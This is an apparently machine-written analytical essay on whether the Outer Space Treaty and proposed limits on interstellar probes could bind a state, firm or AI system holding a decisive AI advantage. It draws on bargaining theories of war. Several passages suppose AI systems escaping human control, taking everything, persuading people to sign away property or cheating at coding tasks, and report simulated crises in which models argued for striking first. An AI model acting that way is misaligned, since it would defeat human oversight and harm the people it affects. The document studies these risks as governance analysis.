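# Whether space restraint rules could bind an actor with decisive AI advantage

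## The space rules, decisive AI advantage and the problem of keeping promises

International space law rests on a 1967 treaty that bars states from claiming the Moon, a planet or an asteroid. Some authors want to add limits on launching probes beyond the solar system, because a probe that could settle another star might permanently decide who controls that star. Both the ban and the proposed limits are restraint rules, which require an actor to leave alone something it may be able to take.

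While the ban has been in force, several powers have been able to punish any state that broke it. Advanced AI might change that. If one government, company or AI system drew so far ahead that nobody could stop or punish it, it would keep the rules only if it wanted to or if someone had already made it unable to break them. How likely either is depends partly on what the rules contain and who has promised to keep them.

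### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966, and it entered into force in October 1967. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, in *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), counted 116 parties at the start of 2025. They include all the major spacefaring nations, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* The whole treaty takes up six pages in the United Nations' (2002) collection of space treaties.

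Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every state the freedom to explore and use outer space, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and requires that this exploration and use serve the interests of all countries. Article II prohibits states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". The two articles are in tension because a state may mine an asteroid but does not come to own it by doing so, and the text does not say how much mining amounts to appropriation. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles with 76 signatory countries by NASA's count, do treat extraction as compatible with Article II. This leaves a very powerful actor wide latitude. With enough machines, it could cover every useful site on a small moon and describe all of it as use, without formally claiming any territory.

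Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for everything their nationals do in space, so if a company's mining fleet breaches the treaty, its government is responsible. A private operator also needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.

The treaty has no means of enforcement, since none of its seventeen articles creates a court, an inspectorate or a penalty. Parties may request consultations if they fear that another party's plans will interfere with their own activities. They agree to inform the UN Secretary-General about their missions as far as is "feasible and practicable". They may also visit one another's stations on celestial bodies after giving notice. These visits are reciprocal, so a state that turns visitors away can expect the others to do the same, but a state whose stations outnumber everyone else's would lose little. Any real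 punishment has to come from outside the treaty and depends on what other governments are willing and able to do.

A party can also withdraw under Article XVI by giving written notice, and the withdrawal takes effect one year later. A government that wanted to annex part of the Moon could give notice, wait out the year and go ahead without breaching the treaty. Other governments would probably still object, since many states that never ratified the space treaties abide by their principles, as the United Nations notes in its foreword. But they would have to base their objection on something other than the state's commitment to the treaty.

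The Moon Agreement of 1979, which goes further than the 1967 treaty and declares lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind", attracted few states. The United Nations treaty register, in *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. France and India signed but never ratified. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, which took effect exactly a year later. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, adds Colombia as a party from March 2024, with a declaration that a segment of the geostationary orbit (the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation) is part of Colombia. That declaration is hard to reconcile with Article II of the 1967 treaty, but no court has standing authority under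 either treaty to rule on it. The United States and China, the two states at the centre of most discussions of an AI race, have therefore accepted the general ban of 1967 but not the more demanding agreement.

### Probes beyond the solar system

No present treaty limits what may leave the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty does not mention other stars, and the freedom in Article I has no distance limit, so a state has a right to launch an interstellar probe. The state must still supervise the launch if a company carries it out, pay for damage to other parties, and avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. It must also consult beforehand if it expects to interfere with others' activities, but a probe bound for an empty star system would not trigger that duty. The Moon Agreement does not restrict such a probe either, since it applies only to bodies within the solar system.

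Article II presumably covers the planets of other stars, since they are also celestial bodies. But it bans only appropriating them, so a probe could still travel to them. If a probe set up factories ten light years away, the first signal of this would reach Earth ten years later, and a legal argument about whether the factories amounted to occupation could only start then. To have any effect on interstellar settlement, a rule more or less has to apply at launch.

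Few people treated this as urgent until writers on AI took it up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect this intelligence explosion to turn space settlement from a distant prospect into a near one. The first missions to other stars could be uncrewed self-replicating probes, small payloads of information and machinery that build copies of themselves, and everything else, from material at the destination. One launch could therefore lead to many settled systems. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. That figure leaves out the launching equipment and slowing down on arrival, and nobody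 has built such a probe. Two parts of the argument do not depend on the exact numbers: a later launch could not overtake a probe already travelling close to the speed of light, and whoever reaches a star system first could keep it if settled systems are easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely.

Inside the solar system, the worry is that resources in space could give one actor dominance on Earth. The Sun emits roughly a billion times more energy than reaches this planet, and whoever captured even a little of the rest could outgrow all rivals without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its influence to that land. Unlike the land Russia took, the asteroids have no inhabitants. A state or company could come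 to dominate the others without making any of them poorer in absolute terms, so they would find it awkward to say what they were retaliating against.

### The proposed limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that international agreements should permit missions beyond the solar system only with "a high degree of international consensus". They also suggest a temporary version, under which nobody sends settlement probes until there is widespread approval. The delay would give people time to work out, with the help of very capable AI, how to govern the settlement of the galaxy before it begins. They think a clause like this might get into a new treaty without much objection because hardly anyone in space law is paying attention to the issue.

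MacAskill returned to the idea in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI. He suggests that travel beyond the solar system could be conditional on international agreement, or that states could allow it only after verifying that its purpose is scientific and not the acquisition of resources. The second option would suit astronomers better but be much harder to apply. If a very small payload could start a civilisation, inspectors would have to know what is in every probe and what its software will do decades later.

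The proposals for resources in general are looser, ranging from outright bans to a requirement of UN approval to widely endorsed norms. They include "if-then" norms, which take effect only after a specified event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two possible triggers, the start of an intelligence explosion and the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such norms are attractive because a government can sign on without believing that either event will ever happen, and gives up nothing in the meantime.

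Both triggers need much more work before anyone could use them. The space economy would reach 1% much sooner if it included satellite television than if it covered only mining and off-world industry, and the proposal doesn't specify which definition to use. For the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest elsewhere in the paper that the world could agree on a marker in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. But the company best placed to measure that share would also be the one whose freedom to act was threatened. Timing is a deeper problem, because an if-then norm starts to bind during an intelligence explosion, when one actor is most likely to pull ahead of all the others. The obligation may therefore take effect just as the means of enforcing it disappear.

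Diplomats are working on something more modest, a set of recommended principles for space resource activities. In the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the chair of a working group reported that its members aim to reach consensus on the principles by 2027. Such principles are not treaty obligations, and there is open resistance to going further. In the transcript of the same session, one delegation, evidently the American one because it speaks of NASA's plans as its own, calls the current legal framework effective and sees no need for further binding agreements.

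### Decisive advantage and who might hold it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. The question about space rules needs a slightly lower bar. Here, an actor has a decisive advantage if its lead in AI and in the power that AI brings is so large that no rival or coalition could stop or punish it. Punishment, or sanction, means any harm that others can impose for a breach, from lost trade to war. An actor that could win any war but would be ruined by a trade embargo does not yet have a decisive advantage.

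Being ahead in AI is therefore not enough. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, which would give them considerable bargaining power over an American leader in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. That leverage would last only until the leader could make its own chips and machines. In the same essay, Forethought considers it plausible that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would eventually bring a decisive advantage, if only because its labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. This is conjecture about a system nobody has, and dominating the economy is different from being immune to attack, but the chain of events that would lead to a decisive advantage is not very far-fetched.

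It also matters whether the advantage comes before or after the breach. An actor might seize resources in space because it is already dominant, or it might become dominant by seizing them. In the second case, the rules could help even without their own enforcer, because a breach would warn other countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if seizing resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. The hard case is an actor that other countries can no longer stop by the time it first breaks a rule.

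A dominant actor could be a state, a firm or an AI system, and the treaty applies to each very differently. A state is the simple case because it made the promise itself, though it also has the right to withdraw on a year's notice. If a century's progress fit into a decade, that year would contain about ten years' worth of change, and the state's rivals might face a far stronger state at the end of the notice period than at the start.

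A firm has made no promise under the treaty, which binds it only through its government. The government must authorise and supervise what the firm does in space, and this works as long as it can withhold a licence, seize assets or arrest directors. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it possible that almost all power could end up with a single company, or even a single person, for instance through control of an automated military. By definition, a firm with a decisive advantage cannot be punished by its own government. Article VI would still hold that government responsible, so the only party with a legal duty to prevent a breach could no longer prevent it.

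The treaty would bind an AI system acting on its own account even less directly. Such a system cannot sign or ratify anything, and it has no government in the way a company does. Under the treaty, the state of registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over a spacecraft, and the software on board is legally part of the equipment. If the software escaped human control, the state would have jurisdiction over a machine it could not control. There would be nobody to negotiate with or license, and any restraint the system showed would have to come from how its developers had built and trained it.

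### Promises that outlast the power to punish

This makes the problem one of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it, because breaking it will be impossible or will leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A tenant's deposit is an everyday example. The landlord has no particular reason to trust a stranger who promises to look after the flat, so he takes a month's rent in advance and returns it only if the flat is in good order. Damage now costs the tenant money, so the landlord can believe the promise without judging the tenant's character. If the tenant could take the deposit back at any time, and no court or police force could do anything about it, the landlord would have to rely on his judgment of the tenant's character again.

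Trade, reputation and the threat of force give states reasons to keep their word because others control something they need. A decisive AI advantage would let an actor take back anything it had handed over as security for its promises.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the difficulty of keeping promises can prevent a bargain that both sides want. Before anybody knows who will reach superintelligence first, the United States and China might both agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, since the gamble usually ends with nothing. But once the race is over, the winner no longer has a reason to share. Both governments can foresee this, so they may refuse to rely on the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments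 credible is very hard, though they hope that AI could help.

The space rules raise the same problem, because equals would make the promise and one of them might have to keep it after the others had lost the power to enforce it. There are broadly five views about what would happen then. The bleakest is that no rule would hold once nobody could punish a breach. A second is that a dominant actor would keep the rules by choice, either from principle or because breaking them would gain it little that it wanted. A third is that engineering could replace punishment, with the limits built into AI chips and into the AI systems that a dominant actor would have to rely on. A fourth is that AI developers can bind themselves by pledge before they have the power to do as they please. The fifth is that rivals can agree on the terms of restraint, and on how to check compliance, while the outcome of the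 race is still open and each has something to lose.

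## The view that no rule would hold

People who think that no rule would hold need to assume only that a dominant actor would rather have more than less, and that by the time it decides, nobody can punish it for a breach. Their argument applies even if the actor is not wicked and signed the Outer Space Treaty in good faith. A government could sincerely promise to leave the asteroids alone and still have good reason to take them ten years later. Political scientists have studied such promises for decades because they help explain why states go to war when a deal would leave both better off.

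### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit itself to moderation. It would like to promise its rival a fair share for good, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, and the rival would like to accept. But both know that the rising state will demand more once it is stronger.

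In Fearon's model, two states divide something that yields a benefit every year. The rising state makes a demand each year, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The most that the rising state can offer today is the whole of this year's benefit, since it cannot bind itself for later years. The rival attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and from next year on, c is the cost of war to the rival, and δ is how much next year's benefit counts compared with this year's.

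Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. If the rising state's chances of winning go from 50% to 55%, the left side of the formula is just below zero, and the rival does better to keep the peace, however small its losses from a war would be. If they go from 50% to 100%, which is roughly what a decisive advantage means, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes that the rising state leaves its rival something. In that case, a rival that waits gets at most one good year, worth 1, and nothing afterwards. If it attacks now, it has an even chance of getting the full 10, so war is worth 5 minus its losses from fighting. It should attack unless those losses would be more than 4, or 40% of the value of everything in dispute.

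Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that several apparently different causes of war are commitment problems. Bargaining fails when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting. For patient states, Powell's condition for a preventive war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If that side's chance of winning rises from even odds to certainty, Δ is 0.5, and its rival prefers war if war would destroy less than a third of the prize.

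A general nuclear war would surely destroy more than that, so the rival might well decide not to fight. This would be welcome, but it would not make the restraint rules any more binding, because a rival that will not fight has to live with whatever terms the dominant actor sets later. Fearon thinks declining states attack because they fear the peace they would otherwise have to accept. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not press it too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have pursued one. Fearon thinks the deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, though he doubts that this logic alone produced the First World War.

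Space resources complicate the argument because they are a source of power as well as a prize. Powell discusses a later result of Fearon's, that the two sides in such a dispute never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side keeps demanding the most that the other will give up to avoid war, and the other keeps agreeing. They fight only if a single concession would shift the balance a lot. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of the value, one concession would have to raise the taker's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. It is hard to imagine one asteroid mine doing that. An actor could therefore become dominant through a long series of breaches, none of them worth a war, and the vague line in Article II between using a celestial body and appropriating it would make this easier.

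Governments often keep agreements because they will need others later. That reason weakens when a single betrayal can permanently decide the outcome. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. It makes no difference how long they expect to share a town, because the usual strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating fails if the victim is dead.

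Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the theory to superintelligence. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence on its own would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, for instance by outgrowing everyone else or disabling their nuclear forces. Since the winner could then go back on any promise to share, other countries have a motive to strike first. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would strike first, with cyberattacks on data centres or even attacks on power supplies. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until a late stage, and that destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. If so, the leader would pull ahead and could later keep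 or break its promises about space as it chose.

### When a breach pays

The same reasoning fits into a short inequality. An actor that weighs only costs and benefits breaks a rule when

V_b − pS − C > V_c

V_b is what the actor gains from breaking the rule, p is the chance that others punish it, S is how much the punishment would hurt it, C is how hard it would be to undo any limit built into its own machines, and V_c is the value of complying. The table uses invented numbers, with V_b at 100 and S at 120 throughout.

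| Situation | Payoff from a breach | Value of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have an even chance of punishing a breach (p = 0.5, C = 0) | 40 | 60 | Complies |
| Decisive advantage (p = 0.02, C = 0) | 97.6 | 60 | Breaches |
| Decisive advantage, with a built-in limit (p = 0.02, C = 40) | 57.6 | 60 | Complies |
| Decisive advantage, with compliance worth more (p = 0.02, C = 0) | 97.6 | 100 | Complies |

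The actor's wishes and the severity of the punishment are the same in the first two rows, and only the chance of punishment differs. An actor in the first row could honestly say that it intended to keep the rule while predicting that it would break it in the second row's circumstances. With these numbers, restraint under a decisive advantage requires C to exceed 37.6 or V_c to exceed 97.6.

The actor also starts to prefer a breach once p, the chance of serious punishment, falls below one in three, so a state facing a 30% chance would already be better off breaking the rule. The view that no rule would hold can therefore apply to actors much weaker than the dominant one it usually describes.

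Each of the more hopeful views depends on a different change to the inequality. If a dominant actor would keep the rules by choice, V_c is higher than the pessimists assume, or V_b is lower because another thousand asteroids add little to what the actor already has. Engineers who want to build limits into chips and AI systems are trying to raise C. A developer's pledge could raise V_c by tying the company's reputation and its staff's loyalty to compliance. It could also raise C if it comes with arrangements that are hard to undo. Rivals who settle terms early and verify compliance raise p while S is still large, and they may also be able to insist on limits that raise C later.

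A pessimist will answer that a dominant actor can change these terms too. It would have the best engineers in the world, many of them artificial, and they might reduce the cost of undoing a limit from 40 to 30. The payoff from a breach would then be 67.6, and the actor would again prefer to break the rule. It could also replace the leaders who valued compliance. Any proposal for restraint therefore has to estimate what C and V_c would be after the actor gains its advantage, which is much harder than measuring them now.

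### Whether today's claims would survive

Some people who work on space governance accept much of this. They argue that their field matters mainly in futures where nobody has already settled control on Earth. It would matter much less if humanity died out, if an AI system took over, or if one person or a small group ran the world and did not care what anyone else thought. It would also matter less if everybody followed the advice of a benevolent superintelligence. In one version of the argument, actors compete first for the Earth, then for the solar system and then for the galaxy. The first contest settles about 70% of the long-term future, and the second settles nearly all the rest. Those shares are a personal guess. One critic suspects that growth on Earth alone could produce a decisive advantage before space mattered.

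The argument has one exception. Someone who took over the world might still be open to advice, and a detailed plan for space could then be very influential. Rules drafted now might therefore matter as a proposal, even though nobody could enforce them.

A similar dispute concerns property. Some commentators on AI expect that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy moons or galaxies, which assumes that property rights will survive superintelligence. Their critics answer that property has always depended on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs' ownership of their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. A chief executive whose superintelligent AI obeyed him alone would be unlikely to step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. Even an AI system that respected the letter of every contract could probably persuade people to sign away their possessions. And if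 several AI systems found it useful to respect one another's property, they might still see no reason to respect humans' property.

The most practical reply is that a chief executive would find it hard to make his company's models serve him personally. Developers train their models to follow a written specification, and he would have to get any such change past his safety staff, his shareholders and the government, or replace many competent people without anyone raising the alarm. If nobody managed to make the change, superintelligence might arrive with the old instructions still in force, including instructions to obey the law, and existing institutions might carry on because nobody had time to replace them. Sceptics doubt that models have absorbed their specifications, because models sometimes cheat at programming tasks. They also think that a company acting together against the rest of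 the world is easier to imagine than one man acting against his company.

Others expect the winners to need rules among themselves. A small group in control of a superintelligence might divide the universe into shares and build the next generation of AI systems to enforce the boundaries. A more general version of this reply comes from evolutionary game theory, where animals that give way to whoever got there first can do better than animals that always fight or always yield. Wolf packs, for example, keep to strict territories because a fight would hurt both sides, but they don't show the same restraint towards rabbits, which can't hurt them.

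These replies do not help the restraint rules equally. An AI system that had really learned to obey the law might also respect Article II, provided its developers counted international law as law. Dividing the universe among the winners could preserve property, but it would be the kind of appropriation that the treaty forbids. The ban also lacks a natural defender, because owners have a reason to protect what they own, while a rule against owning asteroids protects no one in particular.

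### How sanctions fail for a state, a firm and an AI system

Once a state needs nothing that others control, the only pressure left to follow the rules comes from courts, voters, officials and soldiers at home who object to breaking them. Its government could reduce that pressure too, by replacing officials and soldiers with AI agents that would break the law when told to.

Prison is a strong deterrent for most crimes, but a court can try a firm's directors only if their attempt to escape its authority fails. Their chance of punishment is therefore in effect the chance of failure, and if their AI can reduce that to a few per cent, the length of the sentence hardly matters. The firm's government might also decide to take a share of the asteroids instead of prosecuting, which would give it a financial stake in the firm it is supposed to supervise.

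An AI system acting on its own behalf has no directors to arrest and may have no trade to lose. People can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but only while they control every computer that could run a copy. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He expects those abilities to be hard to measure and to increase in sudden jumps, so people might keep making a threat after it had stopped working. Reciprocity is also a problem. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, which leaves humans and AI systems with few limits that both could recognise and respect.

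Current AI models can follow the logic of striking first. In the simulated nuclear crises that *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes, models playing rising and declining powers argued for acting before the balance shifted in every game about a power transition. But the scenario included a hint that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weak evidence of what they would do without it. AI systems may also turn out to be much better than governments at making binding promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers this possibility for a world in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the others. The systems would have to make their promises binding before one of them pulled ahead.

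### How secure the premises are

The bleak view is simplest when the advantage is total and p is zero. History offers few close parallels, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". An intelligence explosion would be such a shift, so their past rarity is only mildly reassuring. Gaps in the advantage could matter more. With p at 0.02, the actor in the table would still comply if its loss from punishment exceeded 2,000, twenty times what it stood to gain. The loss of several cities to a surviving nuclear submarine might be that large.

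The threat of a severe punishment deters only if there is more than a nominal chance that somebody would carry it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They would probably be less willing to risk it over a mine on an asteroid after the rival had gained that advantage. A state that expects to be destroyed in return has little reason to carry out its threat.

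The holder of a decisive advantage may also not know that it has one. The inequality depends on the actor's own estimate of p, and the only sure way to test that estimate is to break a rule and see what happens. An actor that put the chance of effective punishment at 40% would comply even if the true figure were 2%. Delaney observes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, so each side will probably be unsure how far ahead or behind it is. This uncertainty can help make promises of restraint credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries. It finds this very hard if the adversaries are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but much more manageable if they have real doubts, which it considers the more realistic case.

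But uncertainty can produce overconfidence as easily as caution. In 1903, Russia rejected repeated Japanese compromises over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to dare attack. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies but could not reveal it without giving away its plans, and it went to war the next year. An actor that wrongly believed itself dominant might breach the restraint rules out of similar overconfidence. In the table, it would expect a payoff of 97.6 and get 40 on average. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long ambiguous period before very capable AI arrives, when miscalculations of this kind are most likely. Restraint would then fail because an actor misjudged the power of others to punish it, not because that power had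 gone.

The assumption that a dominant actor has a single will is probably the weakest of the three. Fearon assumed it for the sake of his model, but said that domestic politics is doubtless an important cause of war. A real government or company consists of people who want different things, and some of them may refuse to take part in a breach or may warn outsiders. The more work AI systems do, the fewer such people there are, so a company with an automated workforce might come close to having a single will.

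Division does not always favour restraint either. Powell describes how factions within a country that don't trust one another over the division of gains at home can end up in a foreign war that a united government would have avoided. The winners of an AI race might be in a similar position, each afraid that another would launch probes first and take the nearest stars. That fear would give them their own reason to want a ban on launches, which might last as a truce for as long as none of them expected to outgrow the rest.

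## The view that a dominant actor would keep the rules by choice

An actor that nobody can punish may still have its own reasons to hold back. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Several of the possible reasons for restraint support sharing the stars, or waiting before anyone takes them, better than they support a lasting ban on taking any.

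### If there is enough for everyone

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) argues that AI could expand humanity's resources so much that fighting over shares would make little sense. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, treats the value of resources as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling is worth about the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

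Suppose two countries each hold half of everything, and the total grows by 50%. If one of them takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90%, the other is still 200 times as rich as it was. In a 2018 talk, Drexler used the name "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which all parties gain enormously, after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

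The stars are an extreme case. Suppose that 10²² stars are within reach and that an actor values its holdings at the natural logarithm of the number of stars it holds, so one star is worth 0. The last column shows the same outcomes for an actor that values every star equally.

| Outcome for the actor | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes all the stars | 50.7 | 100% |
| Leaves half to others | 50.0 | 50% |
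| Tries to take all, with a 2% risk of ending with one star | 49.6 on average | 98% on average |
| Has one star | 0 | almost 0% |

An actor with logarithmic values gives up 0.7 of 50.7 units of value, or 1.4%, by leaving half the stars to others. Trying to take everything at a 2% risk of ending with one star lowers its expected value by 1.0, so sharing is better. The result doesn't depend much on what the actor has left if it fails. If it would still have a million stars, it should share at any risk above 1.9%. An actor with linear values should try to take everything unless failure is more likely than success.

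Drexler's case for sharing therefore depends on some risk of failure. In his example of two countries, the extra value of taking 90% instead of half is 0.59 on the logarithmic scale, whether the total has grown by 50% or a thousandfold. Growth does increase what each country would get by sharing, and so what a greedy one could lose in a fight. Drexler said in his talk that "greed brings risk", because an attempt to take everything creates conflict. A dominant actor faces hardly any such risk, and without it, taking all the stars is still slightly better than sharing them. Abundance means the actor gives up little by showing restraint, but it needs some other motive to do so. A weak motive might be enough, such as a mild affection for humanity or a reluctance to break its word, because it has to outweigh only 1.4% of the total.

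Sharing may also look like a bigger sacrifice later. Drexler assumes a single decision, made before the expansion, about how to divide what follows. He observes that most people would be far more eager to double an ordinary income than a huge windfall. But by the time a dominant actor had to leave half the stars alone, the windfall would be its ordinary income, and doubling it might seem attractive again. The actor could promise sincerely, expecting to give up little, and later find the sacrifice large. Drexler also admits that some people value power over others, and growth cannot give everyone more of that.

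The sharpest disagreement is over whether value is logarithmic in resources. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, the wealth people held before advanced AI turns into lasting claims on galaxies, and those who own little are still rich by today's standards. One critic replies that extra years of life stay valuable long after extra rooms in a mansion stop adding much. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a mind that runs on computers can live longer if it has more energy for computation. The owner of a single galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. Utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible also have nearly linear values, which the essay *Stratified Utopia* calls "scope-sensitive".

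A large government or company would probably contain people with both kinds of values. Those with logarithmic values would care little whether the distant stars were left alone or went to their more ambitious colleagues. So even an actor that mostly didn't care about distant galaxies might take them.

An actor with logarithmic values would also have reason to reject a total ban such as Article II. If it kept to one star, it would be in the last row of the table, with a value of 0. Going from one star to a thousand would raise that value by 6.9, ten times the gain from going from half the stars to all of them. An actor with these values could easily accept a treaty that divided the stars, or a temporary ban on probes that ended in a division. A permanent ban on taking any stars would deprive it of nearly everything it could hope for.

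### Fear of being next

Self-interest may keep a stronger party from taking others' property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would then worry about being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Assadi, who is chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects AI systems that own property to leave human owners' property alone for the same reason.

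In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi cites the Bolshevik confiscations after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can explain only part of the collapse.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could limit themselves to taking property from owners who no longer produced anything. Assadi answered that an AI system can expect better systems to make it obsolete one day, when it will have savings but no useful work. If owners who produce nothing can lose their property, it will then be in the same position as the humans. This reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that older systems cannot keep up through upgrades. On upgrades, Assadi answered that if AI systems can be upgraded indefinitely,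 perhaps people can be too.

Nobody owns the asteroids, however, so a state that takes one robs no one, and other owners have no obvious reason to think they are next. Some might even welcome it, because mining companies invest more readily in a site they own. Securing property could therefore mean dividing up the celestial bodies, contrary to Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The risk of alarming other owners would give a dominant actor much more reason to leave a rival's working mine alone than an untouched asteroid.

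The 1967 Outer Space Treaty might protect untouched asteroids indirectly. If a state broke the treaty, other governments could reasonably doubt its promises on borders and trade, and do less business with it. But this would harm the state only while it still gained from their trust.

Assadi concedes that an AI system that could defeat humanity alone and quickly build whatever it needed would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". He says the same of a group of AI systems that could coordinate perfectly without property rules. He considers both unlikely. A sudden leap by one system would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In the model he uses, this happens if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. He thinks recent data make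 that condition about as likely as not to hold, but he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because the AI would have to manage without new chips and produce all its own data. If this personal estimate is too low, his argument covers fewer of the futures in which anyone gains a decisive advantage.

Two of Assadi's historical cases show that the incentive for restraint depends heavily on having partners left. Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokees and other tribes from their lands despite its treaties with them. Assadi thinks this hurt Americans, because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars grew worse. The United States still kept the land. In Tasmania, the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with, and he regards this as the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. A state whose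 own machines had replaced its trading partners would have about as little to lose by frightening those partners as the colonists had by taking everything.

### Making an order last

Some political scientists think that powerful states gain from limiting their own power. Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, studied what the winners of major wars did with their sudden power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that limit everyone, itself included. If it builds institutions, it gives up some freedom now, but weaker states are more willing to accept an order that suits it, and that order may outlast its lead. Losing a dispute within such an order is also less dangerous, because whoever wins the dispute cannot use a temporary advantage to gain a permanent one.

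Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make this bargain easier, whereas the theory of commitment problems suggests the opposite. He reasons that a very strong state can more easily give up short-term gains, and that its weaker partners have more to fear and so more reason to want its assurances. After 1945, the United States was further ahead than Britain had been in 1815 or than it had been itself in 1919, and it built far more institutions, including the United Nations and NATO. A dominant actor might likewise accept limits on interstellar probes as one of the concessions needed for an order that others would support willingly.

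A dominant actor would have less reason to keep the rules if it never expected to lose its lead. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) wrote that the United States would have an incentive to loosen its commitments only if its officials thought their country would be the sole superpower forever. Past leading powers have had good reason to expect decline, since other countries eventually catch up. But an actor with superintelligence might grow faster than everyone else indefinitely, or prevent them from building competing systems. If it believed that, it would see no need for institutions to protect its interests after a decline.

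Ikenberry gives two other reasons for self-restraint that do not depend on decline. One is that economies rely on one another, and standing rules take less effort than bargaining over every issue. The United States could not bring its main NATO partners into the Iraq war and had to persuade each contributor separately to send troops and keep them there. An actor with its own automated army and industry would need no contributors. The other is the American belief in the rule of law, which could survive any change in the balance of power. But a company or an AI system might not have such a tradition.

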